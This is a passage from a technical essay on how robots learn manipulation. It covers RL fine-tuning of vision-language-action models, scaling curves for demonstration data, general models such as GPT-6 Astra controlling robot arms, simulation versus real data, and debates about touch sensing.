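Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave the easy parts to a VLA. They freeze the VLA and train an extra network to compress its internal representation of the scene into one short list of numbers, the RL token. Two small networks then learn from the token during practice. One is a Q-function, and the other, called the actor, edits the movement $\tilde a$ that the VLA proposes. In simplified form, the actor looks for the movement $a$ that maximises

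$$Q(x,a)-\lambda\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

where $x$ combines the RL token with readings such as joint positions. The second term penalises departures from the VLA's proposal, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without it, performance fell more than when the team removed any other part of the method, because the actor had to search the whole range of possible movements.

An operator decides when the hard part of the task begins, corrects the robot if necessary and marks the result. The four tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger and plugging in an Ethernet cable. Each took 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. Success at driving the screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest stages of the tasks up to three times as fast.

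Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the median Ethernet insertion took 66 steps after RL, compared with 146 for expert operators and 228 for the original VLA. At 50 steps a second, that is about 1.3, 2.9 and 4.6 seconds. The robot had learned to press on the connector and wiggle it, a behaviour that no demonstration showed and that imitation alone would be unlikely to produce. Fine-tuning the VLA on the operators' corrections gave a similar success rate on this task, so RL's clear advantage there was speed.

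Xu and colleagues also tried HIL-SERL on the Ethernet task, and it failed to learn. They attribute this partly to the control rate. HIL-SERL made 50 decisions a second on their robot, compared with 10 in the original system, so the single reward at the end was spread over many more decisions. Their own actor chooses ten steps at a time, so a stage of 500 steps involves only 50 decisions. A plain success label may be enough for hard tasks, but the learning algorithm has to keep the number of decisions before the reward manageable.

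### The people beside the robot

The obvious objection is that all of these systems need human help to practise. RECAP needs people for labels, corrections and resets. Xu and colleagues add another job, which is deciding when RL should take over from the VLA. They suggest that reward models and progress prediction could automate some of this work. More recent systems still need an operator. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), which covers five real tasks, training begins with 20 successful demonstrations and continues with human corrections.

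Labelling is probably the smallest of these jobs. Training on the Ethernet task took two hours but produced only 15 minutes of robot data, and Physical Intelligence attributes the rest of the time to resets and other overhead. On longer tasks, a person who needs ten seconds to judge a 200-second attempt could keep up with 20 robots. A company with thousands of robots would have to pay many labellers, but labelling would not prevent a company with twenty robots from using RL.

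Real jobs can also remove the need for some resets. A robot that assembles boxes in a factory doesn't need anyone to flatten the last box, because the next flat sheet is waiting. Like Goldberg, Hausman expects working robots to supply data, at a cost that is "basically negative" because the work has value. Hausman's company would benefit if that were true. The argument is also stronger for factories than for homes, where a robot might fold only one load of laundry a day.

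Corrections are harder to spread across many robots, because an operator has to be watching when something goes wrong. About half of the espresso attempts included corrections. A value function could in principle be used to alert an operator when its prediction falls, but the alert may come too late. Springenberg said that the prediction sometimes drops 30 to 40 steps, or less than a second, before the robot fails to insert the portafilter. The T-shirt results suggest that training without corrections is a better option, since those policies improved over two rounds without them. However, training started from a policy that already succeeded most of the time.

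The case for a general reward model is stronger when there are many tasks. An interviewer asked Springenberg whether learning to press coffee grounds made the robot better at folding boxes. He said it did not, and agreed that RECAP was for now a "repeatable recipe". He expects some transfer between similar movements as the data grows. Until that happens, each new task needs its own practice and human judgments of the outcome, so labelling that seems trivial for one task has to be repeated for the next.

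### Is the value function a learned reward?

RECAP may depend on a learned reward more than its use of yes-or-no human verdicts suggests. The policy receives a positive or negative label for each action, not the verdict itself, and except during corrections, these labels are computed using a trained value function. With a lookahead of one second, the verdict directly affects the calculation only in the last second of an attempt. In a 200-second attempt, the other 99.5% of the labels depend on the value function's predictions.

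The value function also closely resembles the progress models that learn from elapsed time. At step $t$ of a successful recording with $T$ steps, those models have the target $t/T$. The value function's target is $-(T-t)/M$, where $M$ is the maximum length of an attempt at that task. For a recording of the maximum length, $M=T$ and the target becomes

$$-\frac{T-t}{T}=\frac{t}{T}-1$$

which is the progress target minus one. Both kinds of model take images and an instruction, and both start from a pretrained VLM. Trained only on successful demonstrations of equal length, they would learn essentially the same thing.

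They differ in how the end of an attempt is judged. Suppose the value function in the five-second example had wrongly given the jammed portafilter a value of −200 instead of −420. The second when it jammed would then have an advantage of +90 and a positive label, and the following second would have an advantage of −200. The total advantage would still be +150, because the error cancels out. Mistakes in the middle of an attempt can harm learning by moving credit to the wrong action, but they can't turn a failed attempt into a successful one. If a reward model also judges the ending, nothing prevents that.

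The protection is incomplete because RECAP reduces each advantage to a positive or negative label, and labels can't cancel out the way numbers can. A policy could learn to jam the portafilter from that one mistaken label and continue until human judgments in a later round corrected the value function.

The quality of the value function may also help explain why plain success labels worked here but not in the SARM2 experiment, where three rounds of practice with such labels did not improve the folding of crumpled shorts. Physical Intelligence's value function had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and Springenberg said that its predictions improved with data from more tasks. If that explanation is right, RL on long tasks still needs a good general model of progress to evaluate the thousands of steps that lead to an outcome, even when a person judges the outcome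 itself.

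## The case for more demonstrations and larger pretraining

Even RECAP pretrains on demonstrations before any robot begins to practise. Some robotics companies think this pretraining matters most. They expect that more demonstrations and larger models will make robots competent at many tasks in many places, and that RL will at most make the resulting policies faster and more reliable.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) makes the boldest claim, in a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, about 31 years' worth, and was adding over 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would collect nearly 60 years of recordings per calendar year, whereas Goldberg assumed one when he estimated the data gap.

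### Scaling curves for robot data

Developers of language models can forecast how much a larger model or dataset will reduce prediction error. Generalist looked for the same regularity in robots, and measured how far the movement its model predicted was from the movement in the recording. It reports three main relationships:

| What Generalist varied | What it measured | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and training compute | Prediction error on a long task left out of training | 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters |
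| Amount of pretraining data | Prediction error after fine-tuning on 16 sets of tasks | Subsets of the 270,000 hours |
| Amount of pretraining data | Success rate on real robots | The same, with 5.6 or over 550 hours of task data |

The smallest model stopped improving early, while the two larger ones kept benefiting from more training. For the amount of data, Generalist fitted a power law:

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

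Here $L$ is the prediction error after fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. Halving the error always takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data. If $\alpha$ were 0.25, that would be 16 times as much, and if it were 0.1, about 1,000 times. The company uses such curves to predict the error on a clothes-handling job after pretraining on a billion sequences.

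Prediction error also measures success only indirectly. A policy that always moves the gripper slightly too far left could have the same average error as one that moves perfectly until it drops the shirt. The real-robot tests are therefore the most important of the three. More pretraining also raised the average success rate in these tests, and the evaluators did not know which model they were judging. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining data with all 550 hours of task data.

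Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than its volume. In its comparison of eight pretraining datasets, the errors on each group of tasks differed by less than 5%. Differences this small can matter, because under a power law with an exponent of 0.1, lowering the error by 4.4% takes about 57% more data.

### Learning from people's hands

In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which it pretrained on half a million hours of data. None of this came from robots. People recorded it with cheap wearable devices while they did ordinary activities, so the model first encountered a robot when the company fine-tuned it, with about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

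| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The gain from 19% to 64% is good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot a great deal, because the two versions differed in their pretraining. The gain from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. GEN-1 had more data and computing power than GEN-0, but Generalist also lists RL, human guidance and new methods of running the model among GEN-1's ingredients. It credits learning from experience with part of the robot's speed, which exceeded that of the demonstrations. So the 99% does not show what pretraining can do alone. The result fits the view that RL's role is to refine a pretrained model, but on these tasks that refinement may have been what made the robot useful.

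Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on everything it has tried.

The company's chief executive, Pete Florence, had worried that robots' ability to generalise came almost entirely from their language-model component. In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, he says that a later model, GEN-1.5, removed much of that worry. It could do a new task after one demonstration, and when a sheet of paper covered the bowl where it had to place a block, it removed the paper without being told to.

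### How π0.7 uses good and bad recordings

Ordinary imitation works poorly on recordings of mixed quality. If half the recordings show a clean fold and half a fumbled one, a policy that copies them all will sometimes fumble. Developers usually discard the poor recordings, which takes work and wastes data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) keeps them and gives the policy information about each recording's quality.

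π0.7 is a VLA from Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters. Its training data includes demonstrations on many robots, attempts by earlier policies, interventions, and video that people filmed from their own viewpoint. Besides the task, the prompt can contain:

- the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door", an idea from the company's earlier model π0.5
- the length of the attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps
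- a person's score for its quality, from 1 to 5
- a label for whether the robot is making a mistake in this part of the recording
- goal images, which show how the scene should look shortly afterwards from up to three cameras
- whether the policy should output joint movements or gripper movements.

During training, the researchers randomly leave out parts of the prompt so that the policy learns to work without them. They include goal images in only a quarter of the examples, because showing the desired result makes the task much easier. When the robot is running, the prompt specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than that of 85% of the recorded attempts. A separate model generates new goal images every four seconds, or sooner if the subtask changes.

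This is close to RECAP's method of asking for actions with a positive advantage, except that people's scores for recordings replace the value function's labels for actions. On tasks that need dexterity, Ai and colleagues also strengthen the effect of the labels with a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. Written in the same form as the RECAP formula, the result is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)\propto\pi(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid m,o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right)^{1+\beta}$$

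where $m$ stands for the requested speed, quality and absence of mistakes. They use values of $\beta$ from 1.3 to 2.2, so the exponent lies between 2.3 and 3.2. In the earlier example of two ways to grip a portafilter, RECAP's default raised the better grip's share from 20% to 43%. An exponent of 2.3 would raise it to 76%.

In an experiment on T-shirts and shorts, Ai and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations and on the full set, both with and without labels for speed, quality and mistakes. With the labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell, while adding worse demonstrations without labels could make the policy worse.

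Training on more data therefore still requires scoring recordings of what robots do, and at Physical Intelligence people do this by hand. A reward model could take over that work, and its mistakes would do less harm than in RL, as with other uses of scores to select data.

### What the generalist learned from RL

On espresso, laundry and boxes, a single π0.7 model roughly matched the separate π∗0.6 specialists, which had been trained with RECAP. It completed more of the varied laundry and more boxes per hour. On its face, this suggests that a broad enough model makes RL unnecessary.

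Ai and colleagues report that they trained π0.7 on data that the π∗0.6 specialists collected during RL training. They describe the process as distillation, in which one model learns to copy what others have already learned. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), gives the same explanation. RL produced the faster, more reliable behaviour, and imitation then combined it in one model.

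Ai and colleagues also trained a version of π0.7 without any attempts that policies had made on their own. It did worse on all the tasks from the π∗0.6 work, and the difference was largest in successful completions per hour. This fits the earlier finding that much of the improvement from RECAP was in speed. However, the removed data also included attempts by policies trained without RL, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in performance was due to RL.

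Distillation weakens the objection that RL on real robots produces a separate specialist for each task, because one generalist can copy all the specialists. But each specialist still needs its own practice, resets and judgments, so distillation reduces the work of deployment more than the work of training.

### A new robot and an air fryer

The better evidence for breadth comes from tasks that π0.7 had not been trained on in the same form. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data mostly on small two-armed robots and had none from its UR5e system, which has two long, heavy industrial arms. π0.7 still folded T-shirts on the UR5e with an 80% success rate. Operators of the small robot tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms.

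Ten experienced operators, averaging 375 hours of practice on various robots, tried to fold a shirt with the UR5e for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average, slightly more than π0.7's 85.6%. This is a fair test of transfer, since neither the people nor the policy had folded a shirt with those arms before. But people would probably improve after a few more shirts, while π0.7 would need more training.

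The air-fryer test is less clear-cut. When Physical Intelligence asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made several false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it through each step, giving instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model on the coaching sessions to give the instructions, and the robot did roughly as well as it had with a human coach. Teaching the task this way saved real effort because nobody had to steer the arms, but someone still had to work out the steps.

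It is unclear how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public dataset. It considered these quite different from the test. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip a robot arm opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues concede that they can't be sure which tasks are new in such a large dataset. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the user benefits whether or not a task is new.

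That is reasonable for judging whether the robot is useful today, but whether π0.7 can combine skills freely matters more for forecasting. If it can, each new recording helps with many tasks, but if it needs a close match, somebody has to record one for every task. One experiment supports the idea that it can combine skills. Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, and performance on short unfamiliar tasks fell much further than when they removed a random 20%. Variety helped beyond the amount of data, although the varied recordings may also have contained more near matches.

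### A general-purpose model at the controls

Large-scale pretraining might also help robots even without any robot data. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can control robot arms on simple tasks without being fine-tuned to do so. Researchers at Nvidia tested it on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time when it worked in a continuing session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3% in a more direct set-up. π0.5 scored 28.0% in Nvidia's own runs. The best specialised model on the benchmark's public leaderboard scored 51.0%, but in different runs.

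Results on real robot arms depend heavily on the task. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Understanding Robots cites the same 95% success rate for a block-and-bowl test by the independent evaluator Robocurve, in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

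In these demonstrations, according to Huxiu, Astra chooses where the gripper should go and standard software calculates how the joints should move. Anthropic found in its own tests that general models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a trained controller.

The model is also slow and expensive. Unwire.hk reports that in Nvidia's tests, the direct set-up took an average of 18.6 seconds per decision and cost $1.96 per successful task, while the Codex set-up cost $36.40. Physical Intelligence's first VLA, π0, takes 0.07 seconds to plan one second of movement. Better software can narrow the gap, but the model is still slow. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve test in which new control tools cut Astra's median time for standing three bottles upright from 16.6 minutes to 4, and raised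 its successes from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 on a simulated humanoid benchmark in November 2026, the highest of nine general models. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem.

Astra's results support the idea that pretraining brings breadth, but they fit poorly with the idea that this breadth has to come from robot demonstrations. They suggest that a model can learn to recognise objects, follow instructions and plan movements mostly from other data, and that robot data matters most for contact and speed. OpenAI seems to agree with at least part of this. It says it merged its separate robotics team into its general research and applied groups because general models turned out to be directly applicable to robots.

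Slowness would also matter much less in a reward model than in a controller, because a reward model that scores each attempt once, at the end, can take 20 seconds to do it. If Astra's understanding of scenes carries over to judging them, models like it could become useful sources of reward well before they can fold a shirt at a reasonable speed. However, the control tests don't measure how well Astra judges attempts.

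### Does imitation leave reliability short?

Critics of relying on demonstrations accept that demonstrations give robots breadth but doubt that they make robots reliable. Small differences in success rate matter a great deal when robots are put to work. GEN-1 takes about 12 seconds to fold a box, so a robot folding continuously would fail about once every 20 minutes at a 99% success rate, and about once every two minutes at 90%.

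The last few percentage points of reliability take a lot of data. In the earlier example of a two-minute fold, a policy that slipped once in 10,000 steps and never recovered failed 45% of the time. To fail only 1% of the time, it would have to slip about 60 times less often. If the slip rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, that would take about 3,600 times as much data. This rough estimate assumes the square-root relationship and ignores the fact that real policies learn to recover. Even so, ordinary demonstrations are an inefficient way to remove rare mistakes, because most of them show situations the policy already handles, while practice exposes the policy to its own mistakes.

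Developers can also use those mistakes to choose better demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the company's partners collect demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. This process can improve reliability without a reward model or RL, but people still have to diagnose the failures and record more data for each job.

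The existing measurements are mixed. GEN-0 reached up to 99% on some tasks, and Generalist describes its fine-tuning as supervised, so imitation can be very reliable when there is enough data for the task. But practice greatly improved π∗0.6, and π0.7 did worse without data from robots acting on their own. Ai and colleagues also report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data but fall to 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They suggest closing that gap with coaching or RL on the new task.

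None of these comparisons tests whether more demonstrations or more RL improves the same starting policy more for equal human effort. Such a test would need about 760 trials of each policy to reliably distinguish a 97% success rate from a 99% one, or 42 hours of robot time per policy if an attempt lasts 200 seconds. The test should also record speed, since a policy that copies people can match their success rate without working any faster than they do.

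## The cases for simulation and for better touch sensing

Robots can collect trials much faster in simulation because many copies can run at once. At normal speed, 760 simulated robots working side by side would finish 760 attempts of 200 seconds each in 200 seconds. Some researchers therefore want robots to do most of their practice in simulation, where a program can also compute the reward. Others think touch is the most important part of handling objects, and that cameras miss it. If either group is right, better scoring of real robot video would not remove the main obstacle.

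### Imitation first, then simulated practice

Vedder expects robot learning to keep following the path of language models, where he says RL now takes most of the computing power spent on training. He thinks robotics is still in the imitation stage, partway between copying whatever data is available and copying carefully chosen examples. As a sign of progress, he cites GPT-6 Astra, which he describes as the first publicly released VLM pretrained on both first-person video of people and recordings of remotely operated robots. If he is right about the pretraining data, Astra's ability to control robot arms without fine-tuning comes partly from robot data.

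Vedder thinks imitation will again fall short, partly because a policy can copy recordings without learning which movements caused the success. An operator might pause before every grasp to check a screen, and the policy could learn the pause as part of the task. RL scores whole attempts, so it doesn't penalize a policy for skipping the pause if the attempt still succeeds.

He has "a high degree of confidence" that this RL will take place in simulated copies of real scenes, and that the policy will then go back to the physical robot. He calls this "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". "Traditional" presumably means a simulator that computes physics from equations, rather than a neural network trained to predict video.

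Companies are already building such copies. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated variations for training and testing. Testing may be the easier use to justify. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rebuilding real scenes as a test bench because trials on physical robots are slow, laborious, hard to reproduce and unsafe in large numbers.

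### What a simulator makes easy

A physics simulator stores the position of every object, so a short program can often compute the reward. For "put the apple on the plate", the main test could be

$$\lVert p_{\text{apple}}-p_{\text{plate}}\rVert<R$$

where the two $p$'s are the horizontal positions of the centres and $R$ is the radius of the plate. The program would also check that the apple is touching the plate and that the gripper has let go. The same approach reaches places a camera can't see. A simulated shirt is a mesh of points with known positions, so a program could detect cloth bunched up underneath a fold.

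A simulator resets the scene by loading a saved state, which can come from the middle of a task. In the earlier invented task with five stages, only one attempt in 3,125 succeeded. If the simulator starts every attempt at the last stage, one in five earns a reward. Once the policy has mastered that stage, practice can start one stage earlier, and so on back to the beginning. With a real robot, a person would have to recreate each half-finished scene by hand.

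Exact copies of a scene also help with credit assignment. Developers often have a language model answer the same problem many times and reinforce the answers that score above average. A simulated robot can likewise start from the same crumpled shirt 100 times, which a real robot can't do because a real shirt never crumples the same way twice. If 30 attempts begin by pulling the left sleeve and 20 of them succeed, while only 14 of the other 70 do, then pulling the sleeve is clearly the better start, and developers don't need a value function to see it.

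Simulated practice is also safe. Sergey Levine, who prefers real data, said on the AI company Imbue's podcast in 2023 that a household robot simply running an RL algorithm would probably wave its arm around, break the window and the dishes, and then break itself.

Nearly every company making a humanoid robot uses simulated RL to teach it to walk, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more*. Skild, a robotics company, trained a policy in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half.

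### Contact, cloth and the gap between simulation and reality

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines the gap as a mismatch between two functions:

$$x_{t+1}^{\text{sim}}=f_{\text{sim}}(x_t,u_t,e),\qquad x_{t+1}^{\text{real}}=f_{\text{real}}(x_t,u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $u_t$ is the robot's command, and $e$ contains the simulator's settings, such as the masses of objects. RL optimizes reward under $f_{\text{sim}}$, so it will readily learn a grip that holds only because the simulated friction is wrong.

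The standard remedy is to vary $e$ during training and look for the policy with the best average total reward, $\mathbb{E}_e[J(\pi,e)]$. OpenAI's robot hand relied on this method, which works if reality behaves roughly like one of the variations. Varying $e$ can't add an effect that the simulator's equations leave out, such as cotton clinging to itself.

Walking is easier to simulate than manipulation because the manufacturer knows the robot's body in detail and a floor hardly changes when a foot lands on it, whereas manipulation involves changing objects. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tested how far variety alone could close the gap between simulation and reality. They generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation across 94,200 environments, an average of less than four minutes in each. A real robot trained on this data completed several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting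 an apple on a plate. Programs rather than RL generated the movements in the data, so the result supports simulated data more than simulated RL.

The same researchers say that inserting parts and handling cloth, rope, food or liquids remain open challenges for simulation. Much of what robots have already learned by practising in the real world falls into these categories, including folding laundry with π∗0.6 and plugging in Ethernet cables. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation than the institute's team.

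A more accurate simulator doesn't always help, though. argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post on control theory, mentions a driving paper in which a simple, inaccurate model of a car's motion did as well as a detailed one. The post argues that nobody knows how accurate a simulator needs to be, so developers have to test the policy on the robot.

The policy also loses access to the simulator's exact information when it moves to a real robot. According to a machine-written summary on Summify, SimToolReal trains entirely with simulated RL and can handle unfamiliar tools, but relies heavily on accurate tracking of an object's position and orientation. One common solution is to train two policies. In a walking example from a Stanford CS224R lecture (2026), RL first trains a "teacher" that receives almost all of the simulator's information, including contacts and friction. A "student" then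 learns to imitate the teacher using only readings that the real robot will have.

For cloth, the student's readings may not contain enough information. A teacher that is given the number of layers in the gripper can respond correctly to one layer or two. But if the camera image looks the same in both cases, the student can't copy the teacher reliably.

### Someone still has to define success

Exact rewards don't guarantee learning. Understanding AI recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. They couldn't get it to work with a reward only for success. When they added rewards for intermediate steps, the robot learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better. The simulator could detect success in every version, so the robot had lacked a starting policy. This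 supports Vedder's order of imitation first, then RL.

Piano playing is a similar case. Sheet music specifies which keys to press and when, so the outcome is about as easy to score as any in manipulation. Yet the dissertation *From Simulation to Reality* treats it as a task where designing a reward wasn't enough, and reports that expert annotations of which finger to use made it learnable.

Each new task also needs its own scene and test of success. Coding agents may take over much of that work. O’Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and others in which agents set up the simulation and write the reward function without any demonstrations. Such an agent could vary the shape of a disposal box and rewrite the reward whenever the arm failed to drop a syringe into it. Eureka, an earlier system, wrote only the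 reward code, whereas these agents also build the simulation. O’Shei objects that the robot then adapts to the simulation's assumptions instead of to real friction and sensor noise. An agent that misunderstands the task could also build its mistake into both the scene and the reward, so the robot would appear to succeed.

Success is easy to define when the task is to put a syringe in a box. It is harder to define for "tidy the table", because the simulator tracks the position of every cup but contains no definition of tidy. A developer could write one, or use a VLM to judge an image of the simulated table. The VLM would then be a learned reward, with much the same weaknesses it has on real video.

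### Video models as simulators

Developers can train a network on recordings to predict what the camera will see after a given movement, instead of writing equations for cloth. A policy could then practise inside the predicted video. Yilun Du and colleagues have trained a related robot system on large amounts of internet video. It lets a robot picture an action before carrying it out, according to Harvard's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination*. Du argues that video is rich in direct information about how the physical world behaves, while language contains little.

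For rewards, a video model gives up the main advantage of a physics simulator:

| | Physics simulator | Learned video model | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | Known exactly | Hidden in the images | Hidden in the images |
| Return to an earlier state | Load it | Supply the earlier frames | A person approximates it |
| Cloth and contact | Follow written equations, often poorly | Follow patterns in recordings | Correct by definition |
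| Who or what judges success | A program | A reward model or a person | A reward model or a person |

Better reward models would matter even more if learned simulators replaced traditional ones. A person can't watch millions of generated attempts, so RL inside a video model would depend on a reward model even more than RL on a real robot does. The policy could also exploit errors in both models. If the video model wrongly shows a sleeve drifting into the gripper, and the reward model scores the result as a good fold, training will reinforce a movement that does nothing in reality. Recordings of failures matter here too, because a video model trained mostly on competent robots may predict that a bad grasp works.

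### Levine's "Sporks of AGI"

Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues against relying on any substitute for real robot data. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he compares three substitutes to a spork, which works as both a spoon and a fork but not very well as either. The three are simulators, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that people use to record data without a robot.

Levine argues that people have to design the correspondence between the substitute and the robot, so the robot can learn only behaviour that works in both. A weak model may confuse simulated and real scenes, so what it learns in one carries over to the other. A stronger model can distinguish them and learn separate behaviour for each, so the useful overlap shrinks as models improve. Developers can hide the difference, for example by withholding detailed images, but this also removes information the robot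 needs. He concludes that substitutes should supplement real data and can't replace it.

For Vedder's proposal, this means a large VLA might get better at folding shirts that look simulated without getting better at folding real ones. But the argument is a prediction about how models generalise, and the success of training robots to walk in simulation shows that the overlap can be large enough to be useful. One reader of Levine's essay replied that enough random variation in the simulations should reduce the problem, and that simulators might improve faster than models learn to tell simulated data from real data. The reader suggested testing this by increasing the share of simulated data and checking whether performance falls.

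Vedder and Levine both want real data first, but they disagree about where the robot should practise. In an interview covered by 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), Levine said that a model might absorb knowledge from other sources better if it already had a basic understanding of the physical world from plenty of real robot data. In Dwarkesh's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he expects a "self-improvement flywheel" in which deployed robots get better by working, and his median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own is 2030.

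Real data is also getting cheaper, which weakens one reason for using substitutes. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, has collected more than a million hours of real-world data. The company pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with its grippers, so a million hours at that rate would cost about $12 million in wages. Levine would count much of this as spork data because people, not robots, hold the grippers, but it still records real cloth and friction.

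Levine's prediction would be wrong if large models gained as much on real tasks from a fixed amount of simulated practice as small models did. Vedder's forecast would be wrong if policies kept improving in rebuilt scenes while their success on real cloth and cables levelled off. It would also be wrong if practice on real robots gave the same improvement for fewer human hours than practice in rebuilt scenes, including the hours spent building and checking those scenes.

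### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, thinks much of this data contains the wrong information. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids.

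His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a fallen match, and takes four times as long, even though she can still see and can feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her fingers. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the kind Johansson studied, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip.

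Brooks also points out that engineers put data into a useful form before speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from it. He therefore disputes companies' view that these systems learned everything from raw data. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks are structured to recognise a cat equally well anywhere in the picture, and language models receive text divided into tokens. No such tradition exists for touch. Nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else, so nobody knows which parts of the signal a robot needs.

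The historical point is sound, and it shows that learning from touch will be hard to start. But his argument also depends on robots needing touch for most jobs, which the history doesn't establish. His experiment with the match suggests that losing touch made the task slow and unreliable, but not impossible.

Brooks adds that RL may be learning the wrong thing, because a policy maps current sensor readings to current actions, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. Newer VLAs partly answer this objection. For example, π0.7 can take the next subtask as part of its input.

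### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, published fifteen household challenges for humanoids. He told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*) that he chose tasks to force progress beyond robots with cameras, simple grippers and no touch sensing. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 using robots with cameras, simple grippers and no force sensing.

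Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, washed a greasy pan and went through a self-closing door. The team fine-tuned a π0.6-based model on demonstrations, with less than nine hours of them for most tasks, and used no RL. The policies succeeded 52% of the time on average and completed 72% of the steps. An ordinary VLM without the robot pretraining never succeeded after fine-tuning and completed 9% of the steps.

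Holson had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. He explains the result by pointing out that wrist cameras can capture force indirectly, because rubber fingertips squash and a knife bends as it presses on bread. For a simple elastic fingertip, the force is $F=kx$, where $x$ is how far the rubber squashes and $k$ is its stiffness. If $k$ were 1 newton per millimetre and the camera could detect movements of 0.1 mm, the robot could detect changes of about 0.1 newtons, roughly the weight of two sheets of paper. The method fails when the object blocks the view or when neither surface squashes or bends.

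The result refutes the strong claim that a robot can't do such tasks without touch, but it's weaker evidence that a robot can do them well. A 52% success rate would be far too low for using a key at home, and Koetsier notes in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here’s Why* that one task used a wooden block in place of dog mess. Holson doubts that the policies would work with a different table, lighting and sock. More demonstrations or RL might raise the success rate without touch, since π∗0.6 improved a great deal with practice.

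Some of the failures had nothing to do with sensing. The robot couldn't turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside. Peeling an orange with the bare gripper was also physically impossible, so the team used a tool and didn't count the result.

### Adding touch to policies and rewards

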